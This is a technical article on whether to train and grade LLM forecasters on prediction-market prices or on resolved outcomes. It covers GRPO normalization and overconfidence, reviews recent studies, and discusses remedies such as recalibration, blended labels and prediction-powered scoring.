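A model trained on faulty market prices can learn the market's errors and repeat them on questions that have no market. Using those prices only for grading makes the model's score misleading but doesn't change the model.

### From a label to a reward

Most of the forecasters described here learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares a model's answers to the same question, typically 4 to 32 answers per question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

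Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but the table omits that step. It shows the advantages of four answers about an event with a 10% chance whose contract trades at 12 cents, with the negative Brier score as the reward.

| Forecast | Price label of 12¢ | Event doesn't happen | Event happens | Average over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.018 | +0.051 | −0.224 | +0.023 |
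| 10% | +0.022 | +0.043 | −0.132 | +0.026 |
| 20% | +0.016 | +0.013 | +0.038 | +0.016 |
| 40% | −0.056 | −0.107 | +0.318 | −0.064 |

Suppose an event has a 10% probability, its market price is 12%, and we compare forecasts of 5%, 10% and 40%. If the label is the price, the 10% forecast scores best on this single question, even though the price is 2 points too high. If the label is the outcome, the 5% forecast scores best when the event doesn't happen, and the 40% forecast scores best when it does. With outcome labels, the 10% forecast scores best only on average, over many similar questions.

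*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes the same trade-off. Outcomes are authoritative but reveal little about which search or reasoning steps helped. Prices provide many targets before a question resolves, but they may reflect poor liquidity, herding or traders' mistakes.

### The case for price labels

The best evidence for training on prices comes from Levy's Oxford thesis. Levy trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 512 Polymarket questions, each with a short news summary written by an AI search tool. The models went through the questions once and wrote 16 answers to each. The reward was the log score with the market price in place of the outcome and the sign reversed, so scores closer to zero are better. Levy trained each size of model twice.

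| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not trained by Levy | −0.62 | |

All three small models ended up closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Training took only two to three hours on a single H100 chip.

Levy chose prices after testing how much noisy labels hurt learning. The test used school math problems with answers between 25 and 75, so that each answer could stand for a probability. One model received a reward for getting close to the correct answer. Another received randomized labels. If the correct answer was 40, the label had a 40% chance of being 100 and was otherwise 0. A third received a reward only for using the right format.

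After 512 problems, the model with correct labels answered about 75% of problems correctly, and the model with the format reward answered 67.5% correctly. Models with randomized labels averaged 65% over several runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Levy concluded that the noise was usually harmful, and that knowing the true probabilities would make training orders of magnitude faster.

This test is the best case for price labels, because the labels that stood in for prices were exactly right. It also used only probabilities between 25% and 75%, where outcomes are noisiest. It counted an answer of 41 as wrong if the correct one was 40, even though a forecaster that is off by one point in that range has done very well.

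### Agreement with the market

Levy also scored the models against market prices on the Polymarket questions. The scores therefore show that the models learned to agree with the market, but not that they became more accurate.

The models could have made much of their progress just by learning that most events on Polymarket are unlikely, which doesn't require much forecasting. Always answering 50% scores −0.69 against any set of prices. All three models started out worse than that, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only slightly better. If the average price was 15 cents, always answering 15% would score −0.42, the same as the trained 1.5B model.

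All three sizes stopped improving at about the same level, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. The labels may also have set a limit. Even a perfect copy of a 10-cent price scores −0.33, so models near −0.3 may have had little room to improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more than the small models did with longer summaries, which suggests that information mattered too.

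Four of the eight summaries that revealed the price were in the set used for the table. Levy capped the penalty on any question at 5 and, in the note added in October 2026, calculated that these four could therefore change the gap between two models by at most 5 × 4/512, or 0.039.

That calculation spreads the effect over all 512 questions, but according to the note, the last 128 served as the validation set. If all four leaks were among those 128, the limit would be 0.156, still less than the gap of 0.2 to 0.3 between the small models and Claude. Claude also saw the same summaries. The leaks therefore don't explain the result, but they could account for more of it than the note's calculation implies.

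Levy also regrets not making the validation questions later than the training questions, though in Levy's experience this makes little difference. Related markets, such as two contracts on the same election, could be split between the two sets.

Levy also tried outcome labels on real questions, using resolved markets from Manifold and Metaculus. Those models could read old versions of Wikipedia articles instead of news summaries. They answered 50% to everything, which Levy blamed on noise in the outcomes. But the questions, information sources and some of the model sizes were also different, so the failure can't be attributed to the labels alone.

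All of Levy's experiments used standard GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation, and Levy acknowledges that this weakens the outcome-based results.

### Why standard GRPO causes overconfidence

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this division makes models overconfident when they train on outcomes. The rewards for the four forecasts in the first table have a standard deviation of 0.206 if the unlikely event happens and 0.063 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers therefore shrinks the large penalties for overconfidence relative to the small rewards for it.

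| Forecast | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.023 | +0.61 |
| 10% | +0.026 | +0.55 |
| 20% | +0.016 | +0.21 |
| 40% | −0.064 | −1.37 |

After the division, 5% gets more reinforcement than the correct answer of 10%. Training proceeds as if the event had a 3.3% chance.

The problem gets worse as the model settles on an answer. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive a general formula for the distorted target. If the model's forecasts are all close to some value f, and the true probability is π, their formula simplifies to

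log-odds of the target = log-odds of π + log-odds of f.

This holds for both Brier and log rewards. When the true probability is 10% and the model correctly forecasts about 10%, training pulls its forecast toward 1.2%. The target falls as the forecasts fall, until the model's forecasts are as low as its answer format allows.

Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The model could answer anything from 1% to 99%. Under standard GRPO, it learned to answer 1% when the true probability was below 50% and 99% when it was above. Without the division, its answers were close to the true probabilities.

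They repeated the test with a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted the results of gene-editing experiments. To measure calibration, they grouped forecasts by stated probability and compared each group's average forecast with how often the predicted events happened. The average gap was 29.2 points with the division and 3.6 points without it. Accuracy on yes/no answers was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

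*AlphaBet* confirms the effect in forecasts of real events, using both Brier and log rewards. The division made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right. Ye and colleagues note that the division could also make forecasts too cautious on questions with more than two outcomes, although their own models became too extreme.

Price labels mostly avoid this problem. A question has only one price label, so dividing all its rewards by the same number can't change which answer scores best. Levy's experiments therefore put outcome labels at a disadvantage compared with price labels. In the math test, the division would have pushed a model that had learned to answer 40 toward 31, then 23, and so on. This could explain some or all of the poor result with randomized labels. It would not explain why the models trained on real outcomes settled on 50%, since the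 division normally pushes forecasts away from the middle.

### Forecasters trained on outcomes

Several groups have removed the division and successfully trained forecasters on outcomes. Turtel and colleagues used 10,000 Polymarket questions. They chose a random date for each question and gave the model only headlines from before that date. The model went through the questions in chronological order and saw each only once, because repeating them taught it the answers. In a later experiment, they added 100,000 questions that another language model had generated.

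With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division cut this share to 7.9%, but some answers then turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Extra penalties for such text reduced both problems.

They tested the models on 1,265 later questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 |
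| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Average of seven answers from the trained model | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price at the same moment | 0.151 |

Training improved the model's accuracy on real outcomes, which Levy's experiment did not test. But the market was still much more accurate than the trained model. A supporter of price labels could reasonably argue that this gap is a reason to train on prices, since a model that learned to match the market would improve a lot even though it would also learn the market's errors.

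Binary questions can also reward bad reasoning, because a model that guesses yes or no has a good chance of being right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained mainly on questions that ask for a name or a place, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into a dataset of 52,183 such questions, called OpenForesight. These questions don't need a market, so they have no market prices to train on.

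The model gives its best answer and the probability f that it is right. Its reward is

- 2 − (1 − f)² if the answer is right, and
- −f² if it is wrong.

The reward is a version of the Brier score plus a point for a correct answer. The extra point doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so the model still does best by stating its true confidence. Adding the point cut the share of questions on which the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence from about 40% to about 4%.

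The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions from May to August 2025. Filtering the questions was essential because more than 40% of those selected contained their own answer. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, explains that training on unfiltered questions made models worse because they learned shortcuts.

Chandak and colleagues also compared question types, training on 20,000 examples each time. Training only on Manifold's yes/no outcomes barely helped with open-ended questions, and training only on open-ended questions didn't help with yes/no questions from Metaculus. A mixture helped with both. Their final training run took roughly 1,000 H100-hours, several hundred times as much as one of Levy's runs, although it used a larger model and about 100 times as many questions.

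#### Results from 2026

Later work has applied outcome training to larger models and to agents that do their own research. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model outperformed one from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes how Mantic, an AI forecasting company, trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions. The model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models it was compared with. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0, always answering 18.8% scores 22.3, and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added about 3 points instead of 7.

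The tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions continued until December 2025. The model could therefore have learned about the test period from later questions, even though it had never seen the test questions.

*AlphaBet* trains an agent to search for news and then forecast the same event on several dates. Its 1,028 Polymarket events produced 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training improved the Brier score of the base model, GLM-4.5-Air, from 0.731 to 0.626 on later events. (Many of these questions have several possible answers, so scores can be as high as 2, and assigning every answer the same probability scored 0.771.) Training with only one date per event improved the base model's score less, to 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome.

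Ye and colleagues also had other models forecast from the articles the agent had found before training and from those it found after. The articles found after training improved the models' Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from better use of the evidence. The trained agent was still less accurate than the crowd forecast.

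Afifi and colleagues trained a similar research agent without showing it market prices. It scored 0.254 on 265 later questions, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, and its calibration error fell from 18.5 to 12.8 points. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, and the market scored 0.189. The questions were difficult because Afifi and colleagues kept only those priced between 10 and 90 cents, so their results also can't show whether training on outcomes works for probabilities near 0 or 1.

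Forecasters can be trained on outcomes without waiting months if the questions resolve quickly. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training an agent on live questions for eight consecutive days, using the Brier score as the reward once the events had resolved. The agent's forecasts improved on a fixed set of 500 questions.

Developers can also reward a model's reasoning without using either prices or outcomes. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), another language model graded how well an agent searched, weighed evidence and updated its probabilities. On 126 Polymarket questions, the agent's Brier score improved from 0.162 before this training to 0.147 after it, still worse than the market's 0.134. The sample is small and covers less than a week. Grading the reasoning keeps errors in market prices out of the reward, but the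 agent can learn the grader's mistakes.

### How many outcomes it takes to beat a price

None of these studies trained the same model on the same real questions with both kinds of label and then graded the results on outcomes. A simple calculation shows when each kind should work better.

Suppose n similar questions all have the same true probability π, and a model learns to answer with their average label. If the outcomes are independent, the average outcome has an expected squared error of

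π(1 − π)/n.

Now suppose that every price is too high by the same amount b, and that the prices have no other error. The average price then has a squared error of b², however many questions there are. The average outcome is expected to be more accurate once

n > π(1 − π)/b².

If prices are 2 percentage points too high, b² is 0.0004. For events with a 1% chance, π(1 − π) is 0.0099, so outcomes become a better training signal than prices after about 25 questions. For events with a 50% chance, this takes 625 questions. The table gives the approximate number of questions for other errors.

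| True probability | Prices off by 0.5 points | Prices off by 2 points | Prices off by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 625 | 100 |
| 10% | 3,600 | 225 | 36 |
| 1% | 396 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 3 | 1 |

Outcomes are much less noisy when probabilities are near 0 or 1, because almost all the events turn out the same way. If 25 events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 78% chance that none does. The average outcome is then 0%, which is 1 point from the true probability, while the price is 2 points away.

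Under the log score, an answer of exactly 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. The model can avoid giving that answer by adding half a Yes and half a No to its count of outcomes. With that adjustment, training on outcomes starts to score better than training on a 3-cent price for a 1% event after about 28 questions, nearly the same number as under squared error.

The calculation may also help explain why Levy found prices useful with 512 questions while other groups succeeded with thousands of outcomes. If the 512 questions were divided into 20 groups of similar questions, each group would have about 26. For events with a 50% chance, the share that happen in a group of 26 is typically off by 10 points, so a price that is off by 2 points is much more accurate. With 10,000 questions, each group would have 500, and the typical error would be 2.2 points.

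#### When outcomes are related

The outcomes of real questions are often related. One fall in the price of bitcoin can settle dozens of contracts the same way, and a thousand of them may contain little more information than a few independent ones. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, the squared error of the average outcome becomes

π(1 − π) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding questions doesn't reduce the first part, ρ × π(1 − π). If prices are 2 points too high and the true probability is 1%, then with a correlation of 2% it takes 48 questions instead of 25 for outcomes to match prices in accuracy. If the correlation is above about 4%, outcomes stay less accurate than prices no matter how many questions are added. At a true probability of 50%, a correlation of 0.16% is enough to cause this.

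*AlphaBet*'s 3,965 tasks have related labels because forecasts of the same event on different dates share one outcome. The tasks give the model more practice with different evidence, but they contain only 1,028 outcomes.

#### Other assumptions

A language model has no list of events with a 1% chance, so it must infer from their descriptions which events are similar. If it groups questions badly, it needs more outcomes than the formula suggests. Prices help because each one applies to a specific question. But Bereket and Leskovec argue that good probability estimates may not be available in advance, and that relying on them in training limits the model's chance to learn more precise ones.

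The outcomes must also be unbiased. If developers train on every question that has resolved so far, they include too many events that happened early, because questions about events that haven't happened stay open until their deadlines. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. Recording errors matter most for unlikely events. If 1% of No outcomes are wrongly recorded as Yes, an event with a 1% chance appears to have about a 2% chance.

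Random price errors matter much less. If prices for 50% events are off by another 5 points in random directions, the number of outcomes needed falls only from 625 to about 619.

### Where price labels help least

The same formula can be applied to the price errors discussed earlier. The number of outcomes needed varies enormously:

| Source of the price error | True probability | Price | Outcomes needed |
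|---|---|---|---|
| One-cent tick, with paid bids | 0.3% | 1.5¢ | 21 |
| Interest on a contract one year from payout | 1% | 2.9¢ | 28 |
| Fitted line for Kalshi's 5-cent contracts | 3.4% | 5¢ | 130 |
| Average Polymarket longshot, weighted by contracts bought | 0.94% | 1.17¢ | 1,800 |
| Polymarket prices of 60–65¢, each contract weighted equally | about 70% | 62.5¢ | 40 |

The first two rows are worked examples, and the others use measured averages. Low prices are not always worse labels than outcomes. The average error for Polymarket longshots is so small that it would take about 1,800 independent outcomes to do better. Mid-range prices can also be poor labels in markets with little trading, but they are very hard to beat in busier ones. It would take about 900,000 outcomes to improve on the error of 0.05 points that Qin and Yang report for prices between 30 and 40 cents.

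The type of reward affects whether a model learns to correct prices near 0 and 1. Fixing a small error there barely changes the Brier score, so a Brier reward provides little training signal for it, even when the labels are outcomes. A log reward provides a stronger signal, but Mantic found that it made training less stable, possibly because the penalties have no limit. Capping the penalty at 5, as Levy did, would make training safer, but with outcome labels, answers of 0.6% and 0% would get the same penalty when the event happens.

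No one has yet shown that outcome training corrects these prices. When Turtel and colleagues simulated bets against Polymarket, their model made almost all its profit on questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. On questions priced near 0 or 1, its bets did no better than chance. However, with only 1,265 test questions, a real improvement of one or two percentage points there would have been hard to detect.

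Prices are most useful for training on contested questions in busy markets, where outcomes are noisy and price errors are small. They are least useful for very unlikely or very likely events in markets that are long-running or have a coarse tick. Prices there are likely to have the largest errors relative to the true probability, and a few dozen independent outcomes could be more useful for training than prices. But in long-running markets, developers may have to wait a year or more for those outcomes.

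## Correcting for price errors

Researchers who suspect a price is wrong can adjust it, use only part of its information, or combine it with outcomes. The table lists six remedies and how much researchers have tried each one.

| Remedy | What goes in | What comes out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Prices and outcomes of resolved markets | A corrected price | Tested on market prices, mostly without a clear gain |
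| Interval labels | The bid and the ask | A range in which forecasts go unpenalized | Proposal |
| Records and filters | The state of the market when the price was saved | A better-described or smaller dataset | Filters already in use for AI forecasters, benefit unclear |
| Blended labels | A price and an outcome for each question | A weighted average of the two | Proposal |
| Prediction-powered scoring | Price scores on open questions, both kinds of score on resolved ones | A corrected average score | Tested in other sciences, a proposal for forecasting |
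| Learned-bias check | A trained model's forecasts on new questions | The error it picked up from prices | Proposal |

### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces a price with the share of similar contracts that paid off in the past. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted the following formula to 58.7 million Kalshi trades:

log-odds of the corrected price = a + b × log-odds of the price.

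The correction moves prices away from 50% if b is above 1 and toward 50% if b is below 1. The constant a shifts all prices up or down. Le estimated a and b separately for each combination of category, time to close and trade size. The table shows some values of b by category and time to close, and how each would change the price of a 10-cent contract if a were zero.

| Category | Less than an hour to close | 24–48 hours | More than a month |
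|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 (5.0%) | 1.52 (3.4%) | 1.73 (2.2%) |
| Sports | 1.10 (8.2%) | 1.08 (8.5%) | 1.74 (2.1%) |
| Weather | 0.69 (18.0%) | 0.97 (10.6%) | 1.37 (4.7%) |

A correction fitted to political markets would therefore make last-hour weather prices less accurate. The constant a matters too. In crypto markets it was typically about 0.41 above or below zero, which on its own would correct a price of 10 cents to either 6.9% or 14.3%.

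Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in b is noise, because many trades share the same outcome. The estimates predicted b poorly for a category left out of the fit. The main analysis used only prices from 5 to 95 cents, so applying its formula to a 2-cent contract means extrapolating beyond the data. Le also doesn't report whether corrected prices would have scored better on later markets, which is the test that matters for a benchmark.

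Qiu and Qiu ran that test on Polymarket's weather markets. They fitted a flexible curve to prices from December to May and applied it to 310 events in July. The average log score went from 1.4450 to 1.4445, and the confidence intervals for the gains in all three scores included zero. They explain that most prices were already nearly right, so correcting the overpriced favorites barely changed a score that covers every contract in an event. One month of data could also be too little to detect a small gain.

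Recalibration helped in one test on Manifold. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. A correction fitted to 11,435 markets that resolved before 2025 lowered the Brier score of day-old prices on later markets of this kind from 0.230 to 0.224. It brought no clear gain for final prices or for markets on outside events. The drop from 0.230 to 0.224 was the only result among twelve comparisons whose 95% interval excluded zero, so it could be luck.

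Even a perfect correction would have had limited value in those markets. Chen and colleagues point out that the prices were inaccurate mainly because they didn't separate the people who would succeed from those who wouldn't. Recalibration can't add that information, because it gives every contract with the same price the same new price.

Recalibration can miss errors caused by subsidies when it pools rewarded and unrewarded markets. Suppose half of all 3-cent contracts are in rewarded markets and have a 1% chance of paying off, while the other half are in unrewarded markets and have a 5% chance. Together they pay off 3% of the time, so the correction leaves the price at 3 cents, which is wrong for every contract. Fitting the two groups separately would solve this, but it leaves fewer outcomes for each fit.

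In a small sample, an apparent price error can easily be due to chance. *Winning by Peeking* describes a forecasting system whose developers sorted 178 resolved Polymarket markets into ten price groups. In the group between 20 and 30 cents, only 12% of 33 contracts paid off. That is only 1.7 standard errors below the expected 25%, and it was the largest deviation among the ten groups.

Timing also matters within a single category. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on which team would win a game. Between four hours and half an hour before the close, prices were almost exactly right. In the last ten minutes, b rose to 1.6 in basketball, 2.1 in baseball and 4.6 in ice hockey. Le's figure of 1.10 for the last hour of sports markets comes from earlier data and averages over such changes.

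The formula also fails there. With a b of 4.6 and a constant of zero, it converts a 40-cent price on a hockey contract to a 13% probability, but Moshrefi found that such contracts almost never paid off in the last ten minutes. Moshrefi leaves open how much a correction would improve later forecasts.

Developers who train on recalibrated prices should fit the correction only to outcomes known before the forecast date, so that the labels don't contain information from the future. They also need to refit the correction when an exchange changes its rewards or tick size, because the old one may no longer apply.

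### Interval labels

The midpoint of a wide spread looks more precise than it is. If a contract has a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 4, the midpoint is 2.5 cents, but a true probability of 1.5% or 3.5% would fit the quotes equally well. An interval label treats the bid and the ask as limits and penalizes only forecasts outside them. With squared error, the penalty is

- (bid − forecast)² if the forecast is below the bid,
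- zero if it is between the bid and the ask, and
- (forecast − ask)² if it is above the ask.

The table compares this penalty with the squared distance from the midpoint. Both are in squared percentage points, so a penalty of 1 equals a Brier score of 0.0001.

| Forecast | Penalty from the midpoint | Penalty from the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 2.25 | 0 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
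| 4% | 2.25 | 0 |
| 6% | 12.25 | 4.00 |

If the true probability is 1%, a perfect forecaster no longer loses to someone who copies the midpoint. The two tie.

The method still penalizes a correct forecast when the true probability is outside the quotes. In the earlier example of a subsidized bid at 1 cent for a contract worth 0.3 cents, a correct forecast is below the bid, and its penalty is about a third of what it would be with the midpoint. Setting the lower limit to zero whenever the bid is at the lowest possible price removes that penalty.

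Liquidity rewards can make the problem worse by narrowing the spread without correcting the price. In Polymarket's market on the return of Jesus Christ, the spread was about 0.1 cents at a price of 3 to 4 cents, so using that interval as the label is practically the same as using the midpoint.

Allowing for interest gives more realistic limits on the true probability. Rearranging the earlier break-even formulas gives a lower limit of 1 − (1 − bid)(1 + r) and an upper limit of ask × (1 + r), where r is the interest earned per dollar until payout. An informed trader would gain by selling at the bid if the true probability were below the lower limit, or by buying at the ask if it were above the upper limit.

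At 4% interest, the limits for the book with a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 4 cents are 0.9% and 4.0% if the payout is a week away, and 0% and 4.2% if it is a year away. If the exchange pays a holding reward, r should be the interest rate minus the reward rate.

Wide intervals do little to separate good forecasts from bad ones. If a neglected market has a bid of 10 cents and an ask of 60, a forecaster can give any probability between 10% and 60% without penalty. In reinforcement learning, if all of a model's answers to a question fall inside the interval, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Interval labels therefore work best as temporary grades, to be replaced by the outcome when the market resolves. Developers should also ignore very small orders, since a single contract at the top of the book could otherwise move one end of the interval.

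### Records and filters

Most of these corrections require more than a price. A useful record would include:

- the bid, the ask and the number of contracts at each of the best several prices,
- the tick size, the time of the last trade and the number of traders so far,
- the days until the scheduled payout, and
- any liquidity or holding reward, with its amount and eligibility rules on that date.

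For an automated market maker, the record should also include the opening price, the size of the subsidy, and the trading activity, because an opening price that nobody has traded on can be mistaken for a crowd forecast. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models with Manifold prices from the date when each model's training data ended. If nobody had traded by then, it used the market's opening probability, which is 50% unless the creator changes it.

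Saving only the best bid and ask misses most of the order book. Dubach found that the best price level on Polymarket typically held about 14% of the contracts waiting at the ten best levels. Blockchain records are a better source than the public order-book feed for whether takers were buying or selling, because guesses from the feed were right only about 59% of the time. When Chen and colleagues reconstructed Manifold prices from every order, they matched the site's final price in 99.4% of markets. When they left out unfilled and cancelled orders, they matched it in 91.9%.

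Researchers can use these records to drop unreliable prices. A limit on the spread in cents treats both sides of a contract equally, whereas a limit on the spread as a share of the midpoint would remove many longshots but keep the matching favorites.

A simpler rule is to drop all prices near 0 and 1. Afifi and colleagues similarly kept only questions priced between 10 and 90 cents. The rule removes many prices with large relative errors, but it also removes the questions from which a model could learn to tell a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance. On ForecastBench, dropping prices within 5 cents of 0 or 1 would remove half of the market questions.

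Losing those questions can do more harm than the faulty prices. Suppose an event has a 0.5% chance and its contract trades at 1.5 cents. A model that copies the price has an expected log score about 0.005 worse than a perfect forecaster's. A model that never learned to answer below 5%, and so answers 5%, scores about 0.035 worse than the perfect forecaster.

It is usually better to drop the price and keep the question, using its outcome as the label. Among 10,000 questions about events with a 2% chance, about 200 of the events will happen, and training on those cases keeps a model from learning to answer zero.

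Filters must also use the price from the forecast date. Suppose 1,000 contracts trade at 3 cents and 30 of them will pay off. A week later, 50 have risen to 30 cents and the rest have fallen to about 1.6 cents. If a researcher now drops every contract below 5 cents, about 30% of the remaining 50 will pay off. A model trained on them would learn that contracts priced at 3 cents on the forecast date are far too cheap, even though the original 1,000 were priced correctly.

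### Blended labels

Instead of choosing between prices and outcomes, developers can average them. Under the assumptions of the earlier break-even calculation, the average outcome of n similar questions has an expected squared error of V = π(1 − π)/n, and the price has a squared error of bias². If the price gets a weight of w and the outcome gets the rest, the expected squared error of the blend is

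w² × bias² + (1 − w)² × V.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w × bias² = (1 − w) × V, so the best weight is

w = V/(V + bias²).

The table shows the result for 100 questions whose prices are all 2 points too high. Errors are in percentage points.

| True probability | Weight on the price | Price error | Typical outcome error | Typical error of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
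| 1% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

A blend does better than either of its components, but only slightly when one component is far better than the other. With 1,000 questions, the best weight on the price falls to 0.02 when the true probability is 1% and to 0.38 when it is 50%.

In training, each question gets its own blended label. At a price of 3 cents and a weight of 0.2 on the price, the label is 0.6% if the event doesn't happen and 80.6% if it does. Across many such questions with a true chance of 1%, the labels average 1.4%, so the model should learn to answer about 1.4%, which is much closer to the true chance than the 3% price. Developers still need to remove GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because these labels depend on noisy outcomes.

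The best weight on the price depends on π and the bias, and nobody knows either in advance. Using the 3-cent price in place of the true 1% raises the calculated weight from 0.20 to 0.42. The blend then has a typical error of 1.02 points, slightly worse than using outcomes alone. Correlation between outcomes also raises the best weight, because the 100 outcomes then contain less information. If each pair has a correlation of 2%, the best weight at a true probability of 1% is 0.42 instead of 0.20.

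Levy attributed other groups' weaker results mainly to their use of final outcomes as labels. Under the formula, that is plausible for a few hundred contested questions in busy markets, but much less plausible for thousands of questions or for events with a 1% chance. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* recommends using both outcomes and market prices as labels, but doesn't show that the mixture trains a better forecaster.

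A model can also do its own blending if it takes the price as an input and is trained on the outcome. The *AIA Forecaster* had a Brier score of 0.075 on ForecastBench market questions when it could use the price, while the price alone scored 0.096. This is evidence that an AI system can improve on prices it has seen, but it isn't a test of blended labels.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends measuring a forecaster's edge over the crowd, which would make it safe to show past prices to the model. Using that edge as a GRPO reward would have the same training effect as using the plain outcome score, because the price's score is the same for every answer to a question and drops out when GRPO subtracts the group average. A model trained this way might learn, for example, that contracts priced at 3 cents a year before payout are usually worth less than that, but this skill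 won't help it on questions without a market.

### Prediction-powered scoring

A benchmark with many open questions can use their prices without treating them as the truth. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. Applied to forecasting, it would work as follows:

1. On the open questions, calculate the score the forecaster would expect if each price were the true probability. For a forecast f and a price q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f².
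2. On the resolved questions, calculate both this price score and the actual outcome score.
3. Average the difference between the two on the resolved questions, and add it to the average price score on the open ones.

Suppose a forecaster's average price score is 0.120 on 1,800 open questions. On 200 resolved questions, its average price score is 0.125 and its average outcome score is 0.135. Adding the difference of 0.010 to 0.120 gives an estimated outcome score of 0.130 on the open questions. Copying prices improves the price score but gives the forecaster no lasting advantage, because the correction adds back the average difference between the two scores.

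The method has worked well in other fields. In a test on galaxy images, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels to establish that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms when they combined the labels with a computer's predictions, and 449 when they used labels alone. Treating the predictions as correct gave confidence intervals that missed the true value.

The gains are smaller in forecasting because even an accurate price leaves the outcome uncertain. Suppose half of the questions have a 2% chance of resolving yes, half have a 40% chance, and the forecaster and the prices both match these probabilities exactly. With 200 resolved questions, the average outcome score has a standard error of 0.0114. Adding 1,800 open questions reduces it to 0.0087, about the same as with 340 resolved questions alone.

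The improvement comes entirely from knowing that some questions are harder than others. If every question had a 1% chance and a 3-cent price, and the forecaster always gave the same answer, the price scores would be identical and cancel out, so the estimate would equal the average outcome score on the resolved questions.

Poor prices can even make the estimate noisier. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by multiplying the predictions' contribution by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 0 removes the predictions from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original method.

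If researchers first recalibrate the prices using the same resolved questions, the corrected prices will look more accurate on those questions than on new ones. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a version of prediction-powered inference that addresses this by repeatedly fitting the correction on part of the data and checking it on the rest.

#### When resolved questions are different

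The basic method assumes that resolved and open questions come from the same population, which is rarely true of prediction markets. Suppose short markets price 1% events correctly at 1 cent, while year-long markets price them at 3 cents. If only the short markets have resolved, the average correction is zero, so on the year-long questions a forecaster who answers 3% still appears to beat one who correctly answers 1%.

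Early resolutions cause even larger errors. Imagine 1,000 markets on whether something will happen within a year, each with a 10% chance spread evenly over the year. After six months, about 50 have resolved, all of them Yes. A forecaster who correctly gave each event a 10% chance has an average outcome score of 0.81 on those 50 and a price score of 0.09. The method adds the difference of 0.72 to the average price score for all 1,000 markets, which is also 0.09, and so estimates a score of 0.81 when the right answer is 0.09.

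Benchmark designers can avoid this by waiting for each question's scheduled closing date, as Turtel and colleagues did. They can also calculate a separate correction for each category and time to payout. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to populations that differ in a known way by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that are underrepresented among the reliable measurements. Weighting cannot help with a contract due in 2050, however, if no similar contract has resolved.

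### Checking what a model has learned

The remedies above reduce errors in labels or scores. Developers who have already trained a model on prices also need to know whether it learned the market's errors. They could check this as follows:

1. Choose questions that opened after the training data ended. Hide their prices, and keep the model's search tool away from market sites.
2. Select the questions on which the model answers below 5%. Do the same for answers above 95%, after converting them to the chance of No.
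3. Compare the average forecast with the share of events that happened, separately for questions from subsidized and unsubsidized markets.
4. Repeat the comparison with a copy of the model trained on outcomes.

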